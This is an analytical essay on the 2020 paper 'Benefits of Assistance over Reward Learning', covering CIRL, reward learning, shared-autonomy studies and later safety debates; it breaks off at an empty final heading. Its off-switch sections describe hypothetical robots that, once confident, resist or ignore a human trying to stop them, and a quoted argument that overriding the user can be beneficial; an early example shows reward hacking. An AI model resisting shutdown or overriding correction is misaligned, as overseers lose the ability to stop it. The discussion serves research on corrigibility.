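# "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" (Rohin Shah and others, 2020) and what became of the assistance approach

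## Two designs for an AI that must find out what people want

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* is a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah, then finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and nine coauthors from the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The coauthors included Stuart Russell, who directs the centre, and Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who had worked on the centre's first paper on the subject in 2016. The paper compares two ways to build an AI that does not start out knowing what its user wants. In reward learning, one part of the system works out the user's goal and a separate part then pursues it. In assistance, a single decision-maker does both at once. It treats the user as part of its environment and the user's goal as a hidden fact about that environment, and it looks for evidence about the goal when that would help. Shah and his coauthors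 argued that assistance is the better design because an AI that plans its learning and acting together can do useful things that the split design rules out.

This is a claim about how an ideal AI would behave. People who argue about assistance often confuse it with the separate questions of whether such an AI would be safe and whether anyone can build one.

### Rewards written by hand and rewards learned from people

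Both designs start from the reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives scores called rewards, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. An engineer usually writes the reward function. Reinforcement learning treats it as a complete definition of the right behaviour in every possible situation, but nobody who writes a reward function has checked it against every situation, as Shah pointed out in an interview with TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning.

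*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens its argument with a vacuum robot from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. If the robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy (its rule for choosing actions) is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, because it can keep earning reward from the same dirt.

An engineer could patch that rule by scoring the state of the floor. For many tasks, though, it is hard to write even a first draft of a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings. Machine learning had already got round a similar problem in image recognition. Nobody can write down which pixels make up a cat, but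 people can label pictures. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, described supervised learning to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) as an effective language for specifying that sort of goal. Perhaps a program could learn the reward function from people too.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program observes how somebody acts and infers a reward function that would explain the actions. The first versions assumed that the person acts perfectly. Researchers now usually assume that the probability of a person choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so good actions are common and serious mistakes are rare but possible. Even so, behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. Somebody who leaves late for work every day may love a slow breakfast or may just be bad at judging time.

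In the early to mid-2010s many people expected to use IRL for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Lawrence Chan, another of Shah's coauthors, recalls the naive version of the plan in a retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026). The plan was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover human values, and then train an AI to maximise the result. People knew at the time that this was naive, but it follows the two steps of reward learning, which are to find out the values and then optimise them.

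Learning from comparisons asks less of the human, who only has to recognise good behaviour and need not demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent at work, and asked which they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

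Here R_A and R_B are the network's rewards for the two clips, each summed over the length of the clip. If A scores two points more than B, the formula gives A about an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's choices, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to score well under the network's current estimate. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. AI companies later used this basic method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

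### The same robot under each design

Stating the difference between reward learning and assistance exactly requires two models of decision-making. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the state of the world at each step, chooses an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, so the agent must keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden part, and update it as it makes observations. Such an agent may therefore benefit from taking an action purely for information, if using that information later gains more reward than the action gives up.

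On TalkRL, Shah gave an example from the paper in which a household robot has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office and the robot cannot reach her. It does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry.

Suppose first that the robot's designers chose reward learning. The robot then has two modules. The first asks Alice questions, or studies what she has done, to estimate theta, the hidden parameters of her reward function (here, which filling she likes). The second uses that estimate to work out which actions would score well. It can bake, but it cannot ask Alice questions. So while she is out, the robot can either bake now, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of making the right pie, or do nothing in the kitchen until the first module has questioned her.

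Under assistance, a single policy chooses among actions that include both baking and asking. The robot faces a POMDP in which theta is the hidden part of the state. Alice is part of the environment, and her behaviour depends on theta, so anything she says or does is evidence about it. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. It asks without being programmed to, because asking is part of the plan with the highest expected reward.

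The second robot does better because it can plan around the fact that it will know more at seven o'clock than it does now. The first robot can't do this, although it can also take uncertainty into account. Its first module can pass on a whole probability distribution over fillings, and its second can maximise the expected reward under that distribution. Shah attributed the benefits of assistance to this integration of learning with acting, and the 2020 paper derives three kinds of behaviour from it.

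Shah distinguished how people train a system from what the system does after training. RLHF is a way of training, and in principle it could produce either robot. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could count as a special case of the 2016 paper's framework, one in which the human may only state preferences. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) instead present the framework as an alternative to RLHF. They argue that RLHF treats the human as an outside source of feedback, while assistance treats the human as another agent in the same environment. Both descriptions seem fair, but a game in which Alice can only compare video clips leaves out nearly everything that makes the pie example work.

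### From hidden goals to a shared game

The idea of assistance is older than CHAI. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, wanted a single theory to cover software that sorts email, homes that open their own doors and machines that help disabled people with chores. Their model, the hidden-goal MDP, is an MDP in which the assistant can see everything except the user's goal. The user picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes they might cook or the folders where they might save a file. User and assistant then take turns, and the assistant may pass. All rewards reflect the user's point of view. The assistant's choice has to depend on the whole history of moves, because any move might help reveal the goal.

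Formally, this is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the goal, which stays fixed. Fern and colleagues proved that even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, like POMDPs in general, and therefore at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This holds even when the environment is deterministic. However, the proof relies on unusual cases in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

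If the user is competent and unneeded help does no harm, an assistant can do well by helping with whatever the user is most likely to do next, without planning further ahead. Fern and colleagues showed that the expected number of missed chances to help under this rule is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is. For a thousand equally likely goals, that limit is about ten. They also built assistants along these lines, which substantially reduced users' work in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a tool that predicts which folder a computer user is looking for. Working software for assistance therefore existed years before the 2020 paper, at least for short lists of goals.

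Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the model into a game with two players, a human and a robot. They called it a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, and people now call it an assistance game. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. At every step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and theta. Only the human knows theta. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each value theta might take. Theta can encode almost any goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding assistant it could be a set of tests the finished program should pass.

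The shared reward fixes a fault in plain IRL. If a robot watches its owner go to the coffee machine each morning and adopts the reward function it infers, it will try to get coffee for itself. In a CIRL game, the robot always aims to get reward for the human, and it learns only what that involves.

The other repair changes how the human is modeled. Fern and colleagues had treated the user as part of the environment and taken the user's behavior as given. In CIRL, the human chooses a strategy too, taking the robot into account, and so has a reason to teach it.

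An example about office supplies shows how a human can teach a robot what they want. The human moves first and makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot sees this move and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If the human chooses the most valuable move on its own, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot assumes this is expert behaviour and infers that θ is below one half. It plans for the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own move, but the robot infers that they hardly care which they get and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

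When the user prefers staples, making one of each is better if 1 + 50 is more than 92(1 − θ), which is true when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry the upper limit is 51/92, so the range is about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who looks only at the immediate reward would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. This is awkward for IRL, which assumes that it is learning from expert demonstrations, because the better a user understands the robot, the more reason the user has to break that assumption.

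Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas, and the robot then lost less reward because it didn't know theta. A program played the human in these runs, so they are evidence that teaching helps the robot, but they don't show whether people would teach this way.

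The 2016 paper also showed that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a single POMDP, in which the robot needs to remember only its current belief about theta. But the human and robot must agree on their strategies beforehand, which the authors conceded is "clearly infeasible in reality". Shah and coauthors took the human's behaviour as given and looked for the robot's best response to it. They showed that this problem is also a POMDP, as Laidlaw and colleagues note. The 2020 paper is closer here to Fern and colleagues than to CIRL, because it again treats Alice as part of the environment. The designers specify in the model how well she teaches, whereas CIRL derived it.

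### Assistance in Russell's programme

Russell saw the assistance game as one part of a larger argument about what AI research should aim at. CHAI opened in 2016 to change what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers assume to be complete and correct. Russell's *Progress Report* (2020), a review of the centre's first four years, gives social media as a case where this approach has already gone wrong. The systems that choose what people read maximise engagement, and Russell blames them for a drift towards extremes.

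His new model has three principles. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, it is explicitly uncertain what they prefer, and it uses human behaviour as evidence of their preferences. Russell wrote that machines designed this way behave cautiously, defer to humans, allow people to switch them off and are, under some conditions, provably beneficial. Most of the later dispute was about this safety claim, which is much stronger than the claim that an assistive robot would make a better pie.

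Russell described the assistance game as only one way to put these principles into mathematics. Outsiders still tended to think of CHAI as the CIRL lab, probably partly because "CIRL" was both the title of a paper and the original term for assistance games. Russell also talked about assistance more than any other part of the centre's work, and his book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019), made the new model widely known. Meanwhile, other people at CHAI were attacking game-playing neural networks to expose their weaknesses, studying the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, or working out how parties with different beliefs could share control of one AI. Even within the work on assistance, Shah cared about CIRL mainly as a formalism, and regarded its results about teaching as examples of what the formalism could express.

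The formalism still lacked a general argument in its favor. In September 2020, Russell's review listed Shah's paper, which was not yet public, as part of an effort to bring the many existing methods of learning preferences under one theory. On TalkRL, Shah said that the idea was not new to the paper and named Fern and colleagues and CIRL as its sources. Shah said the aim was to explain what was so good about these models and why they seemed more promising than other things the field could be doing.

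## What the paper argues

To compare the two designs, Shah and his coauthors wrote each as a mathematical problem. The two problems share most of their parts. Both take an MDP and replace its reward function with a set Θ of possible values of theta, a prior over those values, and a reward function R_θ for each one. Both also include an observation model, which is the robot's assumption about how human behaviour depends on theta. In the pie example, the observation model gives the probability that Alice will answer "apple", or start peeling apples, if she wants apple.

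In a reward learning problem, the solution comes in two pieces. The first turns what it learns from Alice into a probability distribution over theta, ideally by Bayes' rule:

b(θ) ∝ P(θ) × P(Alice's answers | θ)

The second piece takes b and looks for the robot policy π_R with the highest expected reward under it:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t R_θ(s_t, a_t) ], with θ drawn from b

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second piece cannot consult Alice again. Inverse reinforcement learning fits this definition because Alice demonstrates the entire task, usually by steering the robot herself, and the robot then does the task alone in a separate episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

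An assistance problem asks for a single policy. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, restate Shah's definition for the case where human and robot can both see the whole state of the world. Their game consists of the states, the human's actions, the robot's actions, the transition rule, a starting state, the discount factor, and the candidate reward functions with their prior D. Once the human's policy π_H is given too, a solution is any robot policy that maximises

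ER(π_R) = E[ Σ γ^t R_θ(s_t, a_H, a_R, s_{t+1}) ]

The average covers the values of theta drawn from D and everything that might happen when Alice and the robot start acting. No term in this formula rewards the robot for learning about theta.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which like the CIRL paper solves for both players' policies, points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, π_H. This matters even when π_H is fixed, as it is in Shah's version. If Alice says "apple" out of habit whatever she wants, her answer gives the robot no information about what she wants, and the robot can know this only if its model of her includes what she would have said if she had wanted something else.

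### Reward learning as assistance with restrictions

The paper's central result is that reward learning is equivalent to two-phase communicative assistance. Assistance is communicative if the human's actions convey information but don't change the world, and two-phase if the robot first only exchanges information with the human and then only acts.

Relabelling the parts shows why. A reward learning problem becomes an assistance problem if the robot's questions are treated as robot actions and Alice's replies as human actions, with the robot doing nothing else until the questions are over and Alice staying silent afterwards. In that second phase, the robot's belief about theta can no longer change, because Alice is silent and the rest of the world behaves the same way whatever theta is. The best the robot can do is maximise expected reward under the belief it has, which is the job of the second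 piece in reward learning. In the other direction, a two-phase assistance problem can be split where the communication ends, so that the first half is the reward learner and the second half is the planner.

An optimal assistive robot therefore gets at least as much expected reward as an optimal reward learner, because it can do anything the reward learner can do in Alice's kitchen. It may still do worse on a given evening. The result also requires both robots to have the same prior and the same observation model, and that model has to be right.

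This inequality is weak support for assistance, though, because it would hold even if the restrictions never lowered performance. In some tasks they don't, for instance when Alice can answer every relevant question at the start and answering takes no time. The paper's case for assistance therefore depends on the particular behaviours that the restrictions rule out.

### Starting before the answer is known

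One such behaviour is following a plan that depends on feedback the robot hasn't yet received, such as making the pie crust before Alice comes home. To illustrate the possible benefit with invented numbers, suppose Alice is equally likely to want each of the three fillings, the right pie earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95. The crust takes five steps to make, and Alice returns after step five. Asking her and adding the filling take one step each.

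The assistive robot makes the crust, asks, and adds the filling. It finishes at step seven, for an expected reward of 0.95^7, or about 0.70. A reward learner that asks has to wait five steps for Alice and can start the crust only after asking, so it finishes at step twelve, for an expected reward of 0.95^12, or about 0.54. If it guesses without asking, it finishes at step six but is right only a third of the time, which gives 0.95^6 / 3, or about 0.25.

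Shah noted on TalkRL that a reward learner doesn't have to maximise average reward, and could instead be cautious and maximise the reward in the worst case or at the fifth percentile. But caution doesn't help here, because every guess has a worst-case reward of zero, which gives a maximally cautious robot no reason to bake at all.

A fair objection to this example is that somebody could have asked Alice at breakfast. A reward learner that already knew her answer would finish at step six and get 0.74, more than the 0.70 that assistance gets when the robot has to wait to ask. An assistive robot that had asked at breakfast would also get 0.74. So the size of assistance's advantage depends on how much the robot could have found out before it started.

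Starting on the crust before the robot can learn which pie the human wants is an example of a general pattern. Turner and colleagues studied games in which the human reveals the whole reward function at a random time and the robot can learn nothing about it before then. They proved that the value of the robot's behaviour up to that moment splits into two terms. The first is the reward it collects in the meantime, averaged over the candidate reward functions. The second, which they call POWER, measures how well the robot could do from then on, averaged over the same candidates. A finished crust adds nothing to the first term but a lot to the second, because all three pies need it. Restaurants prepare ingredients before anyone orders for the same reason. If the human will never reveal the reward function, only the first term remains, and the robot may as well maximise the average reward across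 the candidates.

When the robot has the same chance p of learning the true reward function at every step, its best plan is also fairly easy to compute. It can solve an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and this reward:

R'(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*_R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the most reward the robot could collect from state s onwards if it knew R was the true reward function. The theorem assumes the human's message arrives whatever the robot does. Turner and colleagues warn that in some environments an agent that tries to keep its own options open might stop people from correcting it.

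### Questions that can wait

If the robot asked Alice everything at breakfast, it would ask questions whose answers it will probably never need. On TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a household robot that has just been switched on and is trying to learn theta. It asks when she likes to have dinner, which is reasonable, but later it asks what colour she would paint her house, if she ever wanted to paint it, and where she would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are about her reward function. A person wouldn't ask about the Martians because the situation will probably never come up. In reward learning, the planner predicts which situations will come up, but the module that chooses the questions doesn't use those predictions. Shah calls the alternative relevance-aware active learning. An assistive robot would ask about the Martians only if it learned that they were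 about to land.

There seem to be two separate points, and only one of them follows from the equivalence result. Whether a reward learner asks about Martians depends on what its designers built the first module to do. If the module's target is an accurate estimate of theta, any question that improves the estimate is worth asking, including one about Martians. But if the designers choose its questions to raise the reward that the second module will collect, it will skip the Martians too. An optimal solution to a two-phase assistance problem chooses questions this way, and according to the equivalence result, so does optimal reward learning. Even the best reward learner, however, can't postpone a question until it is clear whether the answer matters.

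Being able to wait before asking can still be useful. Suppose the robot cooks on nine days in ten, which it already knows how to do to Alice's taste, and paints on the tenth, which is worthless if the colour is wrong. A job done right is worth 1, or 0.95 if the robot delays it by a step to ask a question. Asking about colours every morning gives an average of 0.95, and never asking gives 0.90. A robot that asks only after learning that it must paint that day gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.995. If painting days were rarer than one in twenty, the optimal reward learner would never ask, and would sometimes get the colour wrong.

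### Helping while watching

In the earlier examples, Alice only answers questions. In Shah's last example, she goes about her day in the kitchen while the robot clears up. It starts by putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, because they belong there whatever theta is. When it sees her collecting the ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

This breaks both restrictions at once. Alice's actions change the world as well as carrying information, and the robot learns from them while it is acting. A reward learner could learn the same fact about Alice only across episodes, by watching her bake from start to finish and helping the next time. Shah added that the assistive robot needs to understand enough about how the world works, and about what theta is likely to be, to be confident that fetching the bowl is a good idea. A robot that had never come across baking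 would have to watch first, much as the reward learner does.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a related point about coding tools that autocomplete a programmer's text. These tools predict what the user would type next and offer to type it, but an assistant's actions should complement the user's. In the kitchen example, the assistant should fetch the bowl while Alice gets the flour, rather than reach for the same bag.

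### Learning and acting in rounds

The paper argues that letting the robot alternate between learning and acting does not fix reward learning. It calls this approach interactive reward learning and includes it because, Shah said, people often suggested it. The learning and acting modules take turns but still work separately, so the acting module plans as if the robot would never learn anything more.

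How well this works in the pie example depends on the timing. Suppose nobody can remove a filling once it is in.

| Timetable | What happens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps acting, 10 learning | Makes the crust and guesses at step 6 | 0.25 |
| 10 steps learning, 10 acting | Asks when Alice returns, starts the crust at step 11 | 0.44 |
| 1 step learning, 1 acting | Knows the filling by step 7, finishes at step 12 | 0.54 |
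| 1 step learning, 5 acting | Finishes the crust at step 6, asks, fills at step 8 | 0.66 |
| 5 steps acting, 1 learning | Finishes the crust at step 5, asks, fills at step 7 | 0.70 |

Ordinary reward learning scored 0.54 and assistance scored 0.70. The fourth timetable closes more than three-quarters of that gap and the last one closes all of it, so "does not work" is slightly too strong for this example. But the last timetable succeeds because the learning phase happens to interrupt the robot just as it is about to add a filling at random. Someone who knew how long a crust takes and when Alice gets home could have chosen that timetable on purpose, but they would then have done the planning that the assistive robot does for itself, and would have to do it again for the next recipe.

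### Optimal agents and real users

These comparisons are all between optimal agents. As Shah acknowledged on TalkRL, the paper is about whether the best agent according to its mathematics is the one we want, and it leaves aside how to get such an agent in practice. He said that algorithms that directly optimise the paper's objective still needed to be developed. An exact solution requires tracking the probability of every reward function Alice might have, which takes far too much computation outside small problems. A robot that only approximates the optimal plan could lose some or all of the advantage.

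Earlier work in robotics provides some evidence on this. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues studied robots that a person and a program control together. Most earlier systems followed what the paper calls predict-then-act, in which the program predicts which single goal the user has in mind and gives little or no help until it is fairly confident. Javdani and colleagues instead treated the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP and had the robot help with several possible goals at once. If there are three bites of food on a plate, the robot can turn the fork the right way and move towards all of them before it has identified the one the user wants.

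They couldn't solve that POMDP exactly, so they used a shortcut called hindsight optimisation. For each goal, the program scores the rest of the task as if that goal were known, then averages the scores using its current probabilities. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. The shortcut is quick enough to update the robot's motion fifty times a second, but a robot that uses it never acts just to gain information. With the crust made and Alice at home, it would value asking her and standing still equally, at 0.95^2 (about 0.90), because it expects to know the filling a moment later either way. The studies therefore test whether it helps to act before the goal is clear, not whether a robot can choose good questions. Their comparison also favours assistance more than Shah's does, since his reward learner can act on a whole distribution and need not wait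 until it is confident of one goal.

In the main study, 23 able-bodied people used a joystick to line up a robot arm's fork with one of three bites of food. Each had five tries with each of four methods: steering the arm unaided, predict-then-act, the POMDP method, and a fully autonomous robot. The analysis excluded one person who could not follow the instructions. The POMDP method succeeded more often than predict-then-act, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.0498), and it was clearly faster (p < 0.001). Predict-then-act was not significantly faster than steering unaided. It helped for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29 seconds to reach the confidence level needed to start. Users preferred the POMDP method on this task. The autonomous robot was even faster than the POMDP method, but it did not account for which bite the user wanted.

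In a second task, a person wrapped gift boxes while a robot stamped other boxes on the same table. People spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot under the POMDP method. Results for total completion time were mixed, because a predict-then-act robot can use a better motion planner once it predicts the goal with high confidence.

In the simplest task, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with predict-then-act and once each with the POMDP method. They were faster with the POMDP method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Yet they felt more in control with predict-then-act (p = 0.007) and tended to prefer it, although that preference was not statistically significant. One person noticed that the POMDP method was faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". The people who preferred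 predict-then-act had often used the joysticks to oppose the POMDP robot's movements. Javdani and colleagues had given the robot a cost function that depended only on its distance from the target, so a user's wish to stay in control could not affect what it did.

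## How the paper was received, and whether assistance would be safe

The paper had a mixed reception. In 2020 it won one of four Best Paper Awards at the Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Workshop papers were non-archival, so Shah and his coauthors could still publish the work elsewhere, but ICLR, another large machine learning conference, rejected it. The programmer evanzd collected the scores and decisions for 2,966 ICLR submissions in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2021 OpenReview Data*. The paper's five scores were 5, 6, 7, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. Their average of 5.4 was almost the same as the average for all submissions, and ICLR rejected all fourteen papers that averaged 5.4.

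*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, another paper from the centre, was at the same workshop and won nothing there, but CHAI (2020) lists it among four of the centre's papers that ICLR accepted. The assistance paper, by contrast, seems never to have had an archival version. It isn't among the twelve entries in ML Anthology's *Shah, Rohin*, an index of his conference and workshop papers up to 2025.

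Laidlaw and colleagues still cite the paper, alongside the 2014 and 2016 papers, as a source for assistance games. Shah also relied on the same model in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a 2020 dissertation. There, Shah argued that a robot can learn what people want from the state of a place where they have been living, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. A robot that only maximised the reward function it inferred this way would tend to leave everything where it was. Shah's remedy was to treat the true reward function as something only the human knows, so that the state of the place is one piece of evidence among several.

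Most of the later argument was about safety, and much of it took place in online discussions between AI safety researchers.

### Whether Alice can switch the robot off

The best-known safety result for assistance is about off switches and comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016). In the game, the robot has a plan and moves first. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan at once, perhaps by disabling the switch, it can switch itself off, or it can wait and give the human a chance to switch it off.

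Suppose the robot plans to throw out the newspapers on Alice's kitchen table, and let U be the value of this to her. Alice knows U, but the robot doesn't. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, Alice will stop it whenever U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. That is at least as much as either alternative, and strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, which gives it a reason to keep its off switch working.

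The result depends on two assumptions, that the human is somewhat rational and that the robot is uncertain what she wants. Some invented numbers show how they interact. Let U be either +10 or −10, let p be the probability the robot gives to +10, and let e be the chance that Alice makes the wrong call about the switch. Then:

value of acting at once = 10(2p − 1)

value of waiting = 10(p − e)

Waiting is better than acting when 1 − p is greater than e, so the robot defers as long as it estimates that it is more likely than Alice to be wrong.

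The objection called fully updated deference is that the robot defers only because it is uncertain what Alice wants, and 1 − p shrinks as she teaches it. Suppose the robot starts with p at 0.5 and believes Alice errs 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 4.5 and acting is worth nothing, so it waits, and Alice lets it throw the papers out. She is 19 times more likely to do that if she wants them gone than if she doesn't, so p rises to 0.95. Waiting and acting are now worth the same, if the robot counts only that day's reward. The next morning she lets it go ahead again, and the odds that she wants the papers gone rise to 361 to 1. From then on the robot expects to lose by waiting, because it thinks Alice is more likely to stop it by mistake than for a good reason. It therefore has a motive to get in her way if she reaches for the switch.

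Shah replied that this is fine. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, but parents who cared only about the toddler's good wouldn't kill themselves, since that would be terrible for the toddler. Similarly, an assistant that really knows what Alice wants, and knows that she is about to make a mistake, helps her by carrying on.

A related objection is that an assistive agent eventually turns into one that maximises a fixed reward function, which is what Russell wanted to avoid. Shah thought people fear fixed reward functions because they expect designers to get them wrong, and that a well-specified assistive agent would take great care to get its own right. If such an agent were superintelligent and had a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years would be a millionth of its time. Spending them to learn a single bit about theta would be worthwhile if there were more than a one-in-a-million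 chance that the bit would double the value of the future.

I would accept both replies for an agent whose model of people is correct, but designers want an off switch mainly in case the model is wrong. Suppose Alice wants old newspapers thrown out but not the current day's, and the robot's designers allowed for only two possibilities, that she wants all newspapers gone or that she wants none gone. She lets the robot clear the table on three mornings when all the papers are old. On the fourth, the new paper is there too, and she shouts at the robot to stop. The robot's odds that she wants newspapers gone fall from 6,859 to 1 to 361 to 1, so it attributes the shout to the 5% error rate and carries on. More patience wouldn't help, because the truth is not among the possibilities it considers.

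CHAI knew about this problem. Russell wrote in 2020 that the off-switch result doesn't fully solve the problem of AI systems resisting shutdown, because a robot with a misspecified prior can wrongly conclude that it already knows human preferences perfectly. He claimed only that the off-switch paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem. He also concluded from the centre's other work on obedience that economic pressure will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions, because a robot that always obeys performs worse than one that sometimes doesn't.

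### How wrong the model can be

Every observation model will be wrong somewhere. Russell called some misspecification more or less inevitable when a robot learns goals from human behaviour. Safety therefore depends on how much harm a small error does.

Shah conceded that assistance might have very narrow safety margins, since a slightly wrong observation model could produce a slightly wrong reward function, and maximising even that could end in catastrophe. He agreed with another participant that the margins are narrower still if nobody can switch the agent off. But he doubted that small errors would usually be so disastrous, because a robot would have to misread people very badly to conclude that they don't mind being murdered, given how much evidence there is that they do.

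The same participant's answer to this depends on how the robot learns. Under the usual model, the more Alice values an action, the more likely she is to take it. Suppose she could physically type out a short computer program today that would bring about a wonderful future for everyone, but she won't because she has no idea what to type. A robot that applied the model to her keystrokes would conclude that she doesn't much want that future. People's everyday behaviour is good evidence of what they want for breakfast, but very poor evidence of how they would rank the possible futures that a superintelligent AI could choose between, and mistakes about those rankings would do the most harm.

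Shah agreed that the usual model would do badly if the robot applied it to muscle movements, but he expected any realistic system to learn from what people say as well, and people can say that they don't want to be enslaved. People don't always tell the truth, so the designers would still need a good model of speech, but he thought a lot of work on the observation model could plausibly lead to acceptable results. Ideally, the designers would get the AI to help with that work while they could still turn it off. This seems sensible, but it requires an off switch that works for some reason other than the assistance game.

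Shah said that if narrow margins were the only objection, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance while others looked for approaches with more room for error.

The set of candidate reward functions can also be wrong in a deeper way, because CIRL assumes that theta never changes. Shah thought this was the worst of its false assumptions about people. Designers could let theta include facts such as that Alice prefers sweet food in one decade and healthy food in the next, but a robot might generalise badly from those facts to the decade after. One critic went further and questioned whether help has to involve goals at all. It is fairly obvious how to help a tree, for example by watering it and cutting off dead branches, yet a tree doesn't obviously want anything. Shah answered that people can tell what helps a tree because they can see that it is organised to take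 in water and produce fruit and seeds. He suspected that researchers could extend the mathematics of assistance to cover such cases. Until then, the objection that the model was wrong didn't worry him much unless the critic could also say how the robot would misbehave as a result. The newspaper robot is a small example of the kind of answer he wanted.

### The part the framework leaves blank

After Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, remarked that pessimism about Russell's agenda was widespread, somebody started an online discussion to ask whether he was right and why. Ngo himself thought the robot's uncertainty about its goal was a distraction. He argued that if designers can write a rule that takes human behaviour as input and reliably arrives at a good goal, they have in effect already specified that goal. If they can't, making the robot unsure at the start doesn't help.

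The mathematics partly supports this. The observation model is an input to the assistance problem, and neither Bayes' rule nor planning can correct a bad one. Reward learning, the older approach, has the same limitation. This is a reason to doubt that either approach brings designers much closer to safety, but not a reason to prefer reward learning.

Another critic estimated that 99% of the problem lies in the rule for updating on behaviour, and complained that assistance games put this rule in a small component that people then ignore. Shah was willing to accept a figure like that. He compared assistance to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to how much fuel it burns, and said that someone who wanted to go to the Moon should be excited to discover it, even with nearly all the work of building a rocket still to do. A critic of Russell's programme thought the comparison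 was too generous, because the rocket equation supplies well over 5% of the ideas needed for a Moon landing, while CIRL probably supplies less than 1% of those needed for alignment. These percentages are guesses, and Shah and the critic disagreed about what counts as conceptual work, so the figures mostly reflect how impressed each of them was.

Shah thought there was about a 50% chance that, if people really tried to make assistance work, they would conclude that this objection dooms it. If this had been the only objection, he would have thought those odds clearly justified trying. He attributed the lack of work on the updating rule to how few people worked on assistance games and how hard that kind of research is to do in a university. He also pointed out that Russell had not hidden the gap. *Human Compatible* discusses several reasons why it is hard to infer preferences from behaviour.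 For instance, most of what people do is a small step in some larger plan, so a person writing a summary has not just weighed that against becoming a firefighter.

Shah called assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He was comparing them with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, which he described as poetry in English. Both describe a good outcome without explaining how to build the AI. I think this is about right, though the mathematical version has the advantage that people can prove things about it, including things its supporters might not like.

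Hadfield-Menell took a similar view in 2021, when he told Filan, the host of AXRP, that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He expected them to help researchers find useful problems, such as how an AI can keep track of its uncertainty about a goal. He didn't claim that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would do much by itself to reduce the risk of human extinction.

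The people who had worked on assistance made more modest claims for it than many critics assumed. In the discussion about Ngo's remark, Shah wrote that CIRL was quite promising for some ways of building advanced AI, though not for scaled-up deep learning. He added that most objections to it were bad, including every one posted there so far. He declined to explain why, because his earlier attempts had made no difference.

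### When the robot knows things that Alice doesn't

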